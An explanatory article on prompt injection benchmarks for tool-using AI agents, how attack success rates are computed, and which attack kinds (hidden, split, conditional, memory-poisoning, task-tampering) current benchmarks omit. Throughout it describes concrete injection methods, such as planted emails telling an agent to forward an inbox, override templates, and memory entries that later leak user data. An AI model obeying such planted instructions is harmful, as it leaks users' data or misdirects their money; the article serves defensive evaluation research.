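# Narrow attack definitions in prompt injection benchmarks and false confidence in agent defenses

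## Prompt injection, agent defenses and what an attack success rate measures

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a user's task by calling tools, such as email, files or payments, in a loop. The model reads the task, writes a tool call (a tool's name and arguments), and reads the result before choosing its next call. Language models have no separate inputs for instructions and data, so the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a retrieved web page all arrive in one stream of text, with only some markers between them. In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user exploits this by planting content that the agent reads and that steers it against the user's intent.

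*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a typical case. A user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The agent finds the email, which calls for posting a summary of the user's recent messages to the chat service Slack. The agent looks up the right Slack account and opens the twenty latest emails, one of which contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. If the agent complies, it leaks the inbox but still posts the summary, and the user may never notice. The case is hard because Alice's list was also a set of instructions inside an email, and the agent was right to follow it.

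The attacker's text here is an *instruction override*, planted text that tells the agent to do the attacker's task instead of, or as well as, the user's. Planted content can also do harm without giving the agent a new task. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent settling a refund dispute in which the buyer's evidence cites a false refund policy. The agent still settles the dispute, as the user wanted, but pays out too much. This is *task tampering*, in which planted content corrupts a decision within the user's own task.

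### Threat models and taxonomies

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and controls, and what resources the attacker has. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) specify each part of theirs. Their attacker wants a specific unauthorized tool call, can write to some outside content that the agent will fetch, and knows the agent's prompt templates and tools. They vary whether the attacker has the model's weights or can only query it, and whether the attacker knows the user's exact task or must write one text that works across many tasks. Zhang and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, a vendor or buyer who can write only where that role normally writes and does not know what the user will ask.

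A threat model can assume a strong attacker and still define a successful attack narrowly. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) gives the attacker full access to the model's weights, which few real attackers have, but counts an attack as successful only if the model responds to the injected instruction. It therefore doesn't count cases where the model accepts a planted falsehood as ordinary data.

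A threat taxonomy divides the possible attacks into categories. Some authors state the taxonomy they use. PIAtlas, the catalogue in *SoK* (2026), sorts injections by technique, from a bare command to a payload disguised as a step in the task's procedure. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies the planted text together with the user's task and the surrounding system, because the same sentence can be a legitimate request in one setting and an attack in another.

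A benchmark's test cases imply a taxonomy of attacks even when the benchmark doesn't state one. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested their defense on 1,000 synthetic documents. Every attack in them was a variation on asking the model to drop its instructions and reply with a particular keyword. This was a sensible choice because a keyword is easy to check for, but it meant that the documents covered only one category of attack. Chang and colleagues call this kind of error mistaking benchmark size for coverage.

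### Four families of defense

*Prompt-level* defenses change only the text that the model sees. Hines and colleagues' spotlighting method marks untrusted text so that its origin stays visible to the model, and adds a warning to the system prompt not to follow instructions in text marked this way. The mark can be a pair of delimiters around the text, a special character in place of every space, or a full encoding such as base64. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version for email that inserts a marker every eight characters into the sender, subject and body. It attributes most of the effect to the markers breaking up trigger phrases, which makes the model less likely to recognize them as commands. A simpler defense restates the user's request after every tool result, so that an injected instruction in that result is no longer the last instruction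 the model reads.

Some defenses train the model itself to separate instructions from data. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) puts the developer's prompt and the untrusted data in separate parts of the input, divided by reserved tokens, and filters out text in the data that could forge the boundary. It then fine-tunes a model on examples with extra instructions in the data part, which the correct response ignores. The training minimizes $-\log p(y_w \mid x)$, which raises the probability of the good response $y_w$ to an attacked input $x$. *SecAlign* (Chen and colleagues) also supplies the bad response, which obeys the injection, and trains the model to prefer the good one. The training set contains only two simple kinds of injection, and the evaluation adds more sophisticated ones.

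*Detectors* are classifiers or language models that flag or remove suspected injections before the agent acts on them. Prompt Guard, which Meta describes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), is a small classifier, with 86 million parameters, for detecting indirect injections and jailbreaks, which are direct attempts to override a model's safety training. Such classifiers can rely too heavily on individual words. *InjecGuard* (2024) documents guard models that label a harmless sentence malicious because it contains the word "ignore", an error known as over-defense. The paper's own detector, later renamed PIGuard, is intended to reduce this reliance through training.

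*System-level* defenses limit which actions or data flows the agent may use, regardless of any planted text. In Progent, a language model drafts rules from the user's task about which tools the agent may call and with which arguments, and ordinary code checks every call against them. When the agent tries to forward the inbox, the call fails because no rule allows it to send email. The rules have to expand during the task, since the agent learns that it needs Slack only after opening Alice's list, and an attacker can try to exploit these changes. Progent therefore uses a logic solver to determine whether a proposed change would widen the agent's permissions, and requires explicit approval if it would.

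*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has a language model plan the sequence of tool calls, with a checklist for their arguments, from the user's request alone, before any outside text comes in. A validator then compares each call with the plan. It allows unplanned reading but checks unplanned writing or sending against the user's intent. Another component masks instructions in tool results that conflict with the request, so DRIFT is also partly a detector. Li and colleagues compare DRIFT with CaMeL, which also derives the flow of control and data from the user's request in advance but keeps its plan and policies fixed. CaMeL tracks where each value came from and uses that origin when it applies its policies to each tool call.

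Each of these defenses depends on the attack having some detectable feature. Markers and training help when the harmful part reads as an instruction. A detector works when it can recognize the text, and a rule on tool calls works when the attack causes a call that the task doesn't require. The email about forwarding the inbox has all of these features. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the false refund policy may have none, because it reads as a statement of fact, it is relevant to the dispute, and the agent has to use the refund tool anyway. The choice of test attacks therefore strongly affects how good a defense looks.

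### What the rate counts

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked test runs in which the attacker achieves the goal. The criterion for success varies between studies. In the spotlighting experiments, an attack succeeded if the model returned the keyword. Hofer and colleagues inspect the simulated environment after the run to see whether the email was sent or the money transferred. Zhang and colleagues search the log of tool calls for a specified deviation, such as an inflated refund. Because these are different events, a 5% rate of one is not comparable with a 5% rate of another.

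The success check can also register an attack when there was none. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) reports an easy control for this, which is to run each test item without an injection and see whether the check still registers an attack. The control exposed faults in existing injection benchmarks.

Even when the check for attack success is sound, a low ASR can have causes other than a good defense. An agent that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so evaluators also report *utility*, the share of runs in which the agent completes the user's task. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark, measures utility with and without an attack. In attacked runs, it also requires that the agent cause none of the attacker's side effects. A weak model may also have a low ASR because it follows the injected instructions but fails to complete the attacker's task. Debenedetti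 and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack, and they suspected that such failures by weaker models were the reason.

An attack success rate also depends on how hard the attacker tried. A *static attack* is a text that evaluators fix in advance and use unchanged against every defense. An *adaptive attack* changes in response to the particular defense or its observed behavior. In one automated method that Hofer and colleagues tested, a second language model proposes an injection, receives the agent's reply, its tool calls and a score for how close the attempt came, and then tries again. Debenedetti and colleagues argued that a fixed set of attacks is inadequate for judging robustness because it is extremely easy to build a fragile defense that stops any specific attack. As a middle course, they also ran several fixed attacks on the same test case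 and counted it as a success for the attacker if any of them worked.

### The headline number is a weighted average

Suppose a benchmark has $N$ attacked runs, of which $n_c$ belong to category $c$, and $s_c$ of those succeed. The overall rate is the total number of successes divided by $N$, and it splits up like this:

$$\text{ASR} = \sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\cdot\frac{s_c}{n_c} = \sum_c w_c\,\text{ASR}_c$$

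The weights $w_c$ add up to 1. They are the proportions in which the benchmark's authors wrote test cases of each kind.

Suppose instruction overrides succeed against a defense 2% of the time, and another kind of attack succeeds 40% of the time. The defense's attack success rate would be 5.8% on a benchmark with 90% overrides and 10% of the other kind, 21% on an even mix, and 2% on a benchmark with only overrides. An attacker who finds out which kind works better and uses only that kind would succeed 40% of the time.

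The weights in an overall attack success rate need not reflect any estimate of what attackers do. The first version of AgentDojo pairs every user task in an application with every attacker goal for that application, which produces 629 cases, including 240 for its office suite and 105 for Slack. Attacks on GPT-4o without added defenses succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, which carry a sixth of the weight. Weights based on observed attacks would be better grounded, but they would describe attackers who had not yet faced the defense, and attackers have a reason to send fewer overrides once a defense stops them.

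Averaging hides more when the category rates are further apart. In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, which consists entirely of task tampering, the pooled ASR without a defense is 17.0% and the rates for individual attack types range from 12.4% to 21.8%, so the pooled figure is not badly misleading.

Readers cannot tell from the pooled rate alone which situation applies. No term in the sum is negative, so the overall rate guarantees only that $\text{ASR}_c \le \text{ASR}/w_c$ for any single category. In the 90/10 example, a reported 5.8% is compatible with any rate up to 58% for the minority kind. The bound loosens as a category's weight shrinks, and a category with zero weight has no bound.

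### False confidence and its two sources

False confidence is belief in a defense beyond what its test supports. An attack success rate of 2% can be accurate for the runs in the test and still produce false confidence if a reader takes it to mean that only 2% of all attacks would succeed. The defense may still work well against attacks that nobody tried, but the test gives no evidence that it does.

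The problem can enter the formula through the weights or through the measured success rates. A *coverage gap* is a kind of attack that the benchmark does not contain, so its weight is zero and its success rate does not affect the total. An *effort gap* is a kind of attack that the benchmark contains only in a weak or fixed form, so it has a weight, but the measured $\text{ASR}_c$ is lower than a determined attacker would achieve. Adding more test cases of the same sort narrows the margin of error around the same number but closes neither gap.

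*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found both an effort gap and a coverage gap in the five benchmarks it surveyed. The effort gap is that all five relied on template attacks, although 14 of the 37 attack papers it collected used automated search to write the injection. The coverage gap is that none of the five had tasks in which what the agent reads along the way must determine its next step, as with Alice's to-do list, and so none had attacks tailored to such tasks.

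The effort put into an attack can change the attack success rate (ASR) substantially, even when the tasks and the model stay the same. Hofer and colleagues attacked the small open model Qwen3-4B with two automated methods. A search guided by the model's gradients reached an ASR of 24.1%, and a method in which a second language model rewrites the injection after each attempt reached 45.2%. A better search might achieve a higher ASR than either.

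The boundary between an effort gap and a coverage gap depends on how finely the taxonomy divides attacks. An override written in base64 could count as a separate kind of attack or as a better-disguised version of a familiar one. Chang and colleagues note that evaluators can often encode the attacks in an existing benchmark without changing the task or the attacker's goal, whereas attacks that wait for a condition, persist in the agent's memory or arrive in several pieces typically require changes to the benchmark itself. A gap can therefore be treated as an effort gap if stronger attack text in the existing test cases would close it, and as a coverage gap if closing it requires new tasks, new environments or a new definition of success.

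## How the main benchmarks define an attack

Anyone who builds a prompt injection benchmark has to decide where the attacker can write, what the attacker may want, how to produce the attack text, and which event counts as success. These decisions define an attack for everyone who later uses the benchmark, and they differ across the six main benchmarks.

The two oldest benchmarks date from 2023 and test language models that cannot call tools. OpenPromptInjection, by Yupei Liu and colleagues, defines an attack as a change to retrieved data that makes the model carry out an injected task instead of the intended one, according to *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026). BIPIA, by Jingwei Yi and colleagues, covers five simple applications, four that answer questions about emails, web pages, tables and code, and one that writes summaries. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenPromptInjection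 scores an attack by matching strings in the output, while BIPIA uses a language model to judge it.

The other four benchmarks test agents. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) gives a model a poisoned tool response and checks what the model does next. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti and colleagues) runs the agent in simulated applications whose contents the agent can change. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) adds more places where an attacker can interfere. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tests web browsing on working copies of the forum Reddit and the software development site GitLab.

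| Benchmark | What the attacker controls | Goals | Attack text | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | Data given to a model without tools | A different task in place of the user's | Five templates | String match on the output |
| BIPIA | Outside content in five simple applications | Unwanted output, at worst scams or malware links | Templates | Verdict of a language model |
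| InjecAgent | One field of one tool response | 30 harmful actions and 32 thefts of private data | The bare instruction, or the same with a fixed prefix | The agent calls the harmful tool; for theft, it must also send the data |
| AgentDojo | Marked places in emails, files, web pages and other tool results | 27 in the first release, such as sending money or leaking a security code | A template around the goal, which evaluators can replace | Code checks the final state of the environment |
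| Agent Security Bench | Tool responses, user prompt, system prompt or memory, plus the list of tools | 400 attack tasks with 400 attack tools | Five templates for prompt injection | The agent uses the attack tools |
| WASP | The attacker's own posts, comments and issues on a website | 21 security violations | Two hand-written templates | A rule checks the final state; a language model separately judges whether the agent was diverted |

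### Where the attacker can write

Zhan and colleagues started from 330 simulated tools and kept the 17 whose responses include text that an outsider could plausibly alter, such as a product review or a shared note. The attacker's instruction is the only text in the altered field. They assumed that the agent had already called the right tool, so the test starts when the agent reads the planted text.

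The attacker in Agent Security Bench is much stronger. Besides planting text in tool responses, it can add malicious tools to the agent's toolkit and, in some attacks, alter the user's prompt or the system prompt. Zhang and colleagues justify these powers by pointing to third-party tool platforms and to people who hire others to write their prompts. The results depend heavily on which powers the attacker uses. Averaged over 13 models, attacks through the user's prompt succeeded 72.7% of the time, while indirect prompt injection alone, through tool responses, succeeded 27.6% of the time. The 84.3% in the paper's abstract is for attacks that combine both of these with a poisoned memory.

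Evtimov and colleagues object to powerful attackers of this sort because someone who controls a web shop's checkout page can collect every visitor's credit card number and has no need to hijack an agent. Their attacker is an ordinary user of the site, who can open an issue or write a comment but cannot change the page layout or edit what others have written. This is probably the most realistic placement of the six. However, the templates behind WASP's main results include the user's goal, so they assume that the attacker knows what the user has asked for. Evtimov and colleagues also provide weaker templates that do not assume this.

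None of the six benchmarks supplies attack text that adapts to a defense. The five templates in Agent Security Bench share the same core instruction to use a named attack tool and differ only in what, if anything, comes before it, such as a false notice that the task is complete. A template's wording strongly affects the ASR. Debenedetti and colleagues tried four templates on GPT-4o with the same goals, and the ASR ranged from 3.7% for a bare to-do line to about 48% for a message that poses as an urgent note from the user. The fixed prefix from InjecAgent reached 5.7%.

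A template that makes attacks more effective against one model can make them less effective against another. InjecAgent's fixed prefix, which tells the agent to disregard its earlier instructions, raised the attack success rate against GPT-4 from 23.6% to 47.0% but lowered it against Claude 2 from 11.4% to 3.4%. Zhan and colleagues suggest that the prefix made Claude 2 more alert to the attack. They also acknowledge that a fixed prefix limits how long the test stays informative, because developers can filter it out.

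### One AgentDojo case, step by step

In AgentDojo's office suite, one user task asks who else is coming to a networking event on May 26 and what their email addresses are. The benchmark calls the attacker's goals injection tasks. One injection task in the same suite is to have the agent send an email the user never asked for, containing a short, harmless greeting, to a particular outside address under a given subject line.

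The framework next finds a place for the attack text. Each user task comes with a reference list of the tool calls that solve it, and the framework uses this list to find which attacker-writable placeholders the agent will encounter. For the networking question, the agent has to look up the event in the calendar. In an example from Hofer and colleagues, the returned calendar entry contains the injection, surrounded by ordinary event data.

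An attack in AgentDojo is a short function that takes the attacker's goal and returns a text for each placeholder. The built-in template presents the goal as an important message from the user to the model and asks the agent to carry it out before continuing with the original request. The template addresses both the user and the model by name, so the attacker needs to know both names. Against GPT-4o, adding the correct names raised the attack success rate by only 1.9 percentage points, but a wrong name for either the user or the model cut it from about 46% to about 23%.

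The agent then runs as usual. It searches the calendar, reads the entry with the planted message, and either answers the question directly or calls the email-sending tool first. When it stops, one piece of code checks whether the user's task was completed, for which it can use the agent's answer and the state of the environment before and after the run. Another tests whether the unauthorized email was sent. If the agent sent the greeting and then listed the guests correctly, the case counts as a success for the attacker.

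Now suppose the attacker had put a false address for one of the guests in the calendar entry, and the agent had passed it on to the user. The user might later send something confidential to that address. The agent sent no email, so the check for the attacker's goal would record a failed attack. The error could appear only as a loss of utility, counted with the model's ordinary mistakes.

### Why crossing tasks with goals favors unrelated attacks

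AgentDojo pairs 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals, but only within the same application, which gives 629 cases. InjecAgent pairs each of its 17 user cases with each of its 62 attacker cases, which gives 1,054 test cases, each in a version with the fixed prefix and a version without it. WASP pairs each of its 21 attacker goals with two user goals for the same website and uses two templates, which gives 84 tasks.

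Pairing each attack goal with every user task in a list makes it easier to build a large test, because each goal needs only one success check. But each goal must then make sense alongside every task in the list, so it can't depend on any particular one. "Send this email" meets that condition, but "Make the refund too large" does not, because most of the user tasks involve no refund. Benchmarks built this way therefore exclude attacks whose aim depends on the user's task before anyone has judged whether those attacks matter.

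The attacks in these benchmarks often have little to do with the user's task. InjecAgent had GPT-4 write each attacker instruction from a random sample of nine tools, without seeing any user case. When a user asks for reviews of a dentist, the agent may therefore retrieve one that tells it to unlock the front door or transfer $3,000 for a mortgage. Agent Security Bench has separate tools for ordinary work and for attacks, 20 and 400 respectively. It counts an attack as successful only if the agent uses the attack tools, so misuse of an ordinary tool does not count.

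The same separation helps certain defenses. Debenedetti and colleagues report that the tools for the user's task are also sufficient for the attack in only 17% of AgentDojo's cases. In the other 83%, a defense can stop the attack by withholding every tool that the user's task does not require. They tested such a defense, in which the model selects its tools before it reads any outside data, and the ASR against GPT-4o fell to 7.5%. They attribute this to the many cases in which the user's task only reads data while the attack has to write something. They note that even stricter isolation would not help against a hotel listing that makes the agent recommend that hotel, since the agent's sequence of actions would stay the same.

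Some goals in the grid come closer to this. In one, from the current version of the travel suite by Debenedetti and colleagues, the agent has to tell the user to visit a particular hotel, which requires no unauthorized tool call. But this goal also has to fit every travel task, including a question about the price of a different hotel in Tokyo.

Crossing user cases with attacker instructions also makes a benchmark look more varied than it is. The 1,054 cases in InjecAgent combine only 17 user cases, the settings in which an agent meets planted text, with a larger set of attacker instructions. Yet Zhan and colleagues found that an attack's success was more strongly associated with the user case than with the attacker instruction. On a scale from 0 to 1, the associations were 0.28 and 0.18 for harmful actions, and 0.31 and 0.20 for data theft. Attacks succeeded more often when the planted text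 was in a free-form field, such as the body of a tweet, than in a restricted one, such as the name of a calendar event.

Finally, adding a few attacker goals can shift the whole average. Hofer and colleagues note that later versions of AgentDojo have over 900 cases. The growth comes mainly from the office suite, which went from 6 attacker goals to 14. That suite has 40 user tasks, so the eight new goals added 320 cases and raised its share of the benchmark from 38% to about 59%. GPT-4o had an ASR of 47.7% in the original results. In a later implementation of AgentDojo by Debenedetti and colleagues, it had an ASR of 31.4% under the same kind of attack, while its utility without attacks hardly changed. The code that runs the agent also differed, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to the new mix of cases.

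### How scoring narrows the definition

A check that requires the complete goal counts partial success as failure. One attacker goal in AgentDojo's travel tasks was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o did both in 0% of cases, but Debenedetti and colleagues found that it often did one of the two, which would still harm the user.

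WASP is the only one of the four agent benchmarks that reports diversion and completion as separate attack success rates. A GPT-4o judge determines from the agent's reasoning and actions whether the injection diverted the agent from the user's task. A rule checks whether the attacker's goal was completed, for example whether private data reached the attacker's server. Across the models and setups that Evtimov and colleagues tested, the diversion rate ranged from 16.7% to 85.7% and the completion rate from 0% to 16.7%. OpenAI's o1 had the highest rate on both measures, with diversion in 72 of the 84 tasks and completion in 14.

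The choice between these two numbers can decide whether a defense appears to work. Evtimov and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini in a plain setup and in one that uses the instruction hierarchy, a form of training that teaches a model to give tool results the lowest authority. Completed attacks fell from 2.4% to zero, which on its own would make the second setup look perfectly secure, but diversions rose from 34.5% to 53.6%. The agent finished the user's task in 30% of runs, down from 75%. The 2.4% represents only two of 84 tasks, and the two setups also differ in how the agent operates the browser, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training.

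Evtimov and colleagues use the term "security through incompetence" for attacks that fail because the agent isn't capable enough to complete them. They labeled GPT-4o's actions by hand for one user task and found that in nearly half of the cases, the agent's first step after reading the injection served the attacker. It then often clicked on something irrelevant or returned to the user's request. If that is why attacks failed, a low completion rate from early 2025 is a poor guide to later agents. These agents can follow a longer series of steps without losing track, so the same attack text could become more dangerous.

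Agent Security Bench accounts for incompetence differently, by multiplying the share of tasks an agent completes when not under attack by one minus its attack success rate (ASR). Mixtral-8x7B had the lowest ASR for indirect injections, 4.8%, but it completed none of the ordinary tasks and so scored zero on the combined measure. This keeps a useless agent from ranking as secure, but a capable agent that is easy to attack can get the same score as a weak agent that is hard to attack.

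Wang and colleagues criticize the scoring in five of the benchmarks (all but WASP). They argue that four of them rely on rigid yes-or-no criteria, such as a matched string, a particular function call or a flag in the environment, and so miss attacks that succeed in substance but fail the exact check. The reported ASR would then be too low. They recommend judging the whole course of the agent's reasoning and actions instead. The argument is plausible, and the Paris hotel is an example, but Wang and colleagues do not measure how many successful attacks the existing checks miss. They also slightly misdescribe Agent Security Bench, listing it as checking the environment's state, whereas its own paper defines success as use of the attack tools.

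A judge of the whole run would normally be another language model, and an injection good enough to deceive the agent might deceive the judge as well. Debenedetti and colleagues chose checks written in code for this reason. Pinjari and Saint-Germain used a language model for a related task, screening recorded agent runs, and found that harmless runs written to resemble attacks misled it, which suggests that the worry about judges is justified. Reporting both a strict check and a judge's verdict, as WASP does, at least lets readers compare the two.

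Wang and colleagues also criticize the benchmarks for lacking tasks like Alice's to-do list, where the agent's next step depends on what it reads. Without such tasks, they argue, a defense can lower the ASR by ignoring or refusing whatever the agent reads along the way, with little loss of utility. To test this, they built AgentPI, a benchmark made up of such tasks. For instance, the user may ask the agent to take an account number from a file or to act only if a certain condition holds. They ran eight defenses on it with GPT-4o-mini.

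Progent and MELON both cut the success rate of attacks that switch the agent to an unauthorized tool to nearly zero. MELON does this by rerunning the agent without the user's task to see whether it makes the same calls. Neither defense did much better than no defense against attacks that changed an argument, falsified a condition or corrupted a calculation. With Progent, the agent's utility also fell below 30% when there was no attack. These results come from one small model, but they are experimental evidence for the criticism of tasks, and the criticism of scoring has no such evidence.

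### The case for fixed tests

There were good reasons to build these benchmarks this way. Debenedetti and colleagues estimated that running all 629 security cases on GPT-4o cost about $35 in 2024, and the 97 user tasks without attacks another $4. At that price, a small research group can test every version of a defense. A fixed set of cases also lets two groups compare their results directly, and a check written in code always gives the same result for the same final state. A narrow public test is also better than a private one, which outsiders can neither repeat nor use to track progress, and Evtimov and colleagues note that many of the tests model developers cite in their safety documentation are private.

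A fixed test can show that a system is vulnerable. If a plain hand-written template diverts o1 in most cases, that is enough to conclude that the model is unsafe in that setup. A low attack success rate, however, is weak evidence of security, and several benchmark authors caution against treating it as more. Zhan and colleagues measured a rate of 6.6% for a version of GPT-4 trained to use tools, but warn that they made no serious attempt to optimize the attacks.

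Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could replace its attacks. Each attack is just a function that takes a goal and returns a text, so a researcher can add a new one without changing the tasks or the checks. Hofer and colleagues added their automated searches this way, and the US AI Safety Institute added tasks that give the agent access to a terminal. Replaceable attacks do much to close effort gaps. Attacks that corrupt the user's own task are harder to add, because each needs a goal and a check written for that task.

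However, an extensible framework helps only if evaluators extend it. The later implementation of the benchmark by Debenedetti and colleagues comes with one attack, a version of the "important message" attack. According to its documentation, the US and UK AI safety institutes have developed better attacks, but these are not public and the implementation does not include them. Anyone who runs it without writing a new attack measures resistance to a single template whose wording has been public since 2024.

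## Which kinds of attack the benchmarks leave out

Identifying the attacks a benchmark leaves out requires an independent list of attacks it could have included. The most detailed list for indirect prompt injection is the taxonomy by Chang and colleagues, which has nine dimensions with two categories each. They used it to audit nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo and WASP, and then generated attacks of an underrepresented kind to test whether the omissions mattered.

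### Why the taxonomy includes the user's task and the system

Most earlier taxonomies sort injections by features of the attacker's text, such as its technique or how the attacker hides it. Chang and colleagues argue that it is often impossible to tell from the text alone whether there is an attack. Suppose a document contains an instruction to send the completed report to a certain address. The agent should treat the instruction as part of the content if the user asked for a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to do what the document says.

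Whether a message is an attack also depends on the surrounding system. An email asking for details of a planned stock market listing could be a routine request from a colleague or an attempted theft by an outsider. The wording can be identical, so telling them apart requires knowing who sent the email and which senders the system trusts.

Chang and colleagues classify the planted text together with the user's task and the system's relevant features, such as its trust policy, tools and memory across sessions. Their scheme can't fully classify a list of attack texts alone, because three of its nine dimensions require the user's task and three others depend on the system.

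The benchmarks also label attacks by what the attacker intends, regardless of what the agent does. A weak model may lose track of the user's request after reading an injection meant to leave that request intact. If the labels depended on the outcome, a benchmark's coverage would change with each model tested.

A distinction becomes a dimension only if it captures something the other dimensions don't and makes a material difference to defenses. It makes such a difference if it changes whether a defense can address the attack, what the defense has to observe, where it has to intervene or what it has to assume. The name of the bank in a fraudulent transfer, for example, would not qualify.

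Attacks through an agent's memory can get around some defenses that limit what untrusted content can cause. These defenses stop an outsider's email from directly triggering a sensitive action, but the email may still get the agent to save a rule in its long-term memory. In a later session, the agent may treat that rule as its own trusted guidance, so the limits on untrusted content no longer apply. To stop this, a defender also has to control what the agent writes to memory and how it reuses what it saved.

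### The nine dimensions

In the table below, the second category in each row generally needs more work from the attacker or an extra capability in the system.

| Dimension | First category | Second category | Example of the second category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source label | Untrusted source | Trusted source | The instruction is in an email from inside the company, which the system trusts |
| Fragmentation | One piece | Several pieces | One web page has the agent start a file server, and another has it open the server to the internet |
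| Visibility | Visible | Hidden | The text is in a part of the page's code that the browser doesn't display |
| Interpretability | Plainly readable | Needs decoding | The text is in base64 |
| Conditionality | Unconditional | Conditional | The agent should act only if the user later asks it to pay the invoice |
| Effect on the agent | No lasting change | Lasting change | The agent stores a rule to copy every future invoice to the attacker |
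| Topic | Unrelated to the task | Related to the task | A summary of an invoice gives a lower total than the invoice itself |
| Intended effect | Changes which actions the agent takes | Changes only arguments or output | A payment that the user requested goes to the wrong account |
| User's task | Disrupted | Preserved | The report goes to the user's supervisor, as requested, and also to the attacker |

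Each kind of attack that the benchmarks leave out can get past some kind of defense. A detector that reads every input separately can miss an attack split into pieces that may each look harmless. MELON reruns the agent without the user's task, so it can miss a conditional attack if the rerun never meets the condition. Defenses that fix a plan in advance can block an extra payment, but if they check only the names and order of the tool calls, they won't detect that an expected payment has the wrong recipient. A check that the user's task was done correctly will miss an attack that also sends a copy of the user's report to the attacker.

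The second category isn't always harder to defend against. A person looking at a page won't see text hidden in its code, but a detector that reads the code can find it. A small classifier that can't decode base64 may miss an instruction written in it, or may flag the instruction because it is encoded. Chang and colleagues state that the categories don't rank attacks by difficulty.

The dimensions also interact. An attacker can make an attack relevant to the task by adding a condition, so that it acts only when the user raises a certain subject. An attack that changes only content and lets the agent complete the user's task can evade checks on both actions and task completion.

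### What the nine benchmarks contain

Chang and colleagues chose the benchmarks for variety. Besides AgentDojo, WASP and AgentPI, they included two that grew out of public attack competitions: IPIArena, which has 41 scenarios, and LLMail-Inject, which targets an email assistant. Four others focus on unusual kinds of attack. DualView covers malicious content that reaches trusted sources, StepJack covers attacks split into several pieces, and Sleeper Memory and Trojan Hippo cover attacks on an agent's memory.

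Most of these benchmarks concentrate on attacks that are visible, in one piece, plainly readable and unconditional, and that have no lasting effect on the agent. Hidden, split, conditional and memory-changing attacks appear mainly in the benchmarks built to study them. The other dimensions vary more, even within a single benchmark. In AgentDojo, for instance, the relationship between the attacks and the user's task differs across applications.

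The nine benchmarks together therefore look much more complete than any one of them. A developer who tests a defense only on AgentDojo gets no evidence about split attacks, even though StepJack includes them.

The two memory benchmarks show how serious an omitted kind of attack can be. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) simulates an email assistant that remembers things between sessions. When the agent reads a single email from the attacker, it stores a hidden instruction in its memory. Nothing happens until the user mentions a sensitive subject such as taxes or health, perhaps many sessions later. The agent then emails the attacker what the user said.

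With no memory defense, the attack still succeeded up to 100% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 85% against GPT-5-mini after 100 harmless sessions. Das and colleagues tested four memory defenses, which cut these success rates to between 0% and 5% in most configurations, but some made the assistant much less useful for certain tasks.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026), which introduces the Sleeper Memory benchmark, studies planted documents that make an assistant remember something false about its user. For example, the assistant might store a false memory that the user wants all exported files uploaded to a particular outside address. GPT-5.5 stored such false memories up to 99.8% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 that were intended to change an agent's actions. When an assistant retrieved a false memory in a later session, it took the attacker's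 intended action in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model.

These rates are not directly comparable with AgentDojo's, because both groups used automated search to improve their attacks. Das and colleagues ran a separate search for each combination of subject, memory system and defense, with up to 40 rounds of revision. The high success rates therefore reflect this search as well as a new kind of attack. But a test that ends after one session would miss these attacks however well they were written, because the harm happens in a later session.

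### Counting combinations

Two categories can each appear somewhere in a set of benchmarks without ever appearing in the same attack. There may be hidden attacks and conditional attacks, for example, but no attack that is both. Chang and colleagues therefore checked every pair of dimensions. There are 36 ways to choose two dimensions out of nine, and each pair of two-way dimensions allows four combinations:

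$$\binom{9}{2}\times 2^2 = 36 \times 4 = 144$$

They found that 19 of the 144 combinations (13%) appear in none of the nine benchmarks. Most of the missing combinations join the second category of one dimension with the second category of another, such as hidden and conditional. Each pair of dimensions has one such combination, for a total of 36, and 15 of them (42%) are untested. Only 4 of the other 108 (about 4%) are untested.

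Covering every pair of categories is a lenient standard. A full description of an attack takes one category from each dimension, which allows $2^9 = 512$ different profiles. Each pair of categories appears in 128 of them, so a single untested pair leaves at least a quarter of all profiles untested. Chang and colleagues wrote an example of all 512 for an email assistant, so the untested combinations can at least be constructed.

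A large number of test cases doesn't guarantee broad coverage. Each test case has one profile, so it covers one combination for each of the 36 pairs of dimensions. A thousand more cases with the same profile would cover the same 36 combinations.

In principle, just six cases could cover all 144 pairs. The first case would have the first category in every dimension. In the other five, each dimension would take its second category in exactly three cases, and no two dimensions would use the same three. There are ten ways to choose three cases out of five, which is enough for nine dimensions. Any two of these sets overlap, so the second categories of any two dimensions appear together at least once. Because no two sets are the same, each second category also appears with the first category of every other dimension. Six cases would still be far too few to measure an attack success rate (ASR).

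LLMail-Inject, close to the opposite extreme, has 208,095 distinct attack texts but only four scenarios, which determine the attacker's goal and the intended effect. Chang and colleagues labeled the scenarios, not the individual texts, so there are only four profiles, which cannot cover all 144 combinations however many texts each has.

Giving each scenario a single label may also understate the range of attacks in LLMail-Inject. People competing to get past defenses wrote its texts, and some may have used encodings or conditions that such a label doesn't record. Chang and colleagues labeled every attack in IPIArena separately, but they labeled AgentPI from its paper's description because the full dataset is not public.

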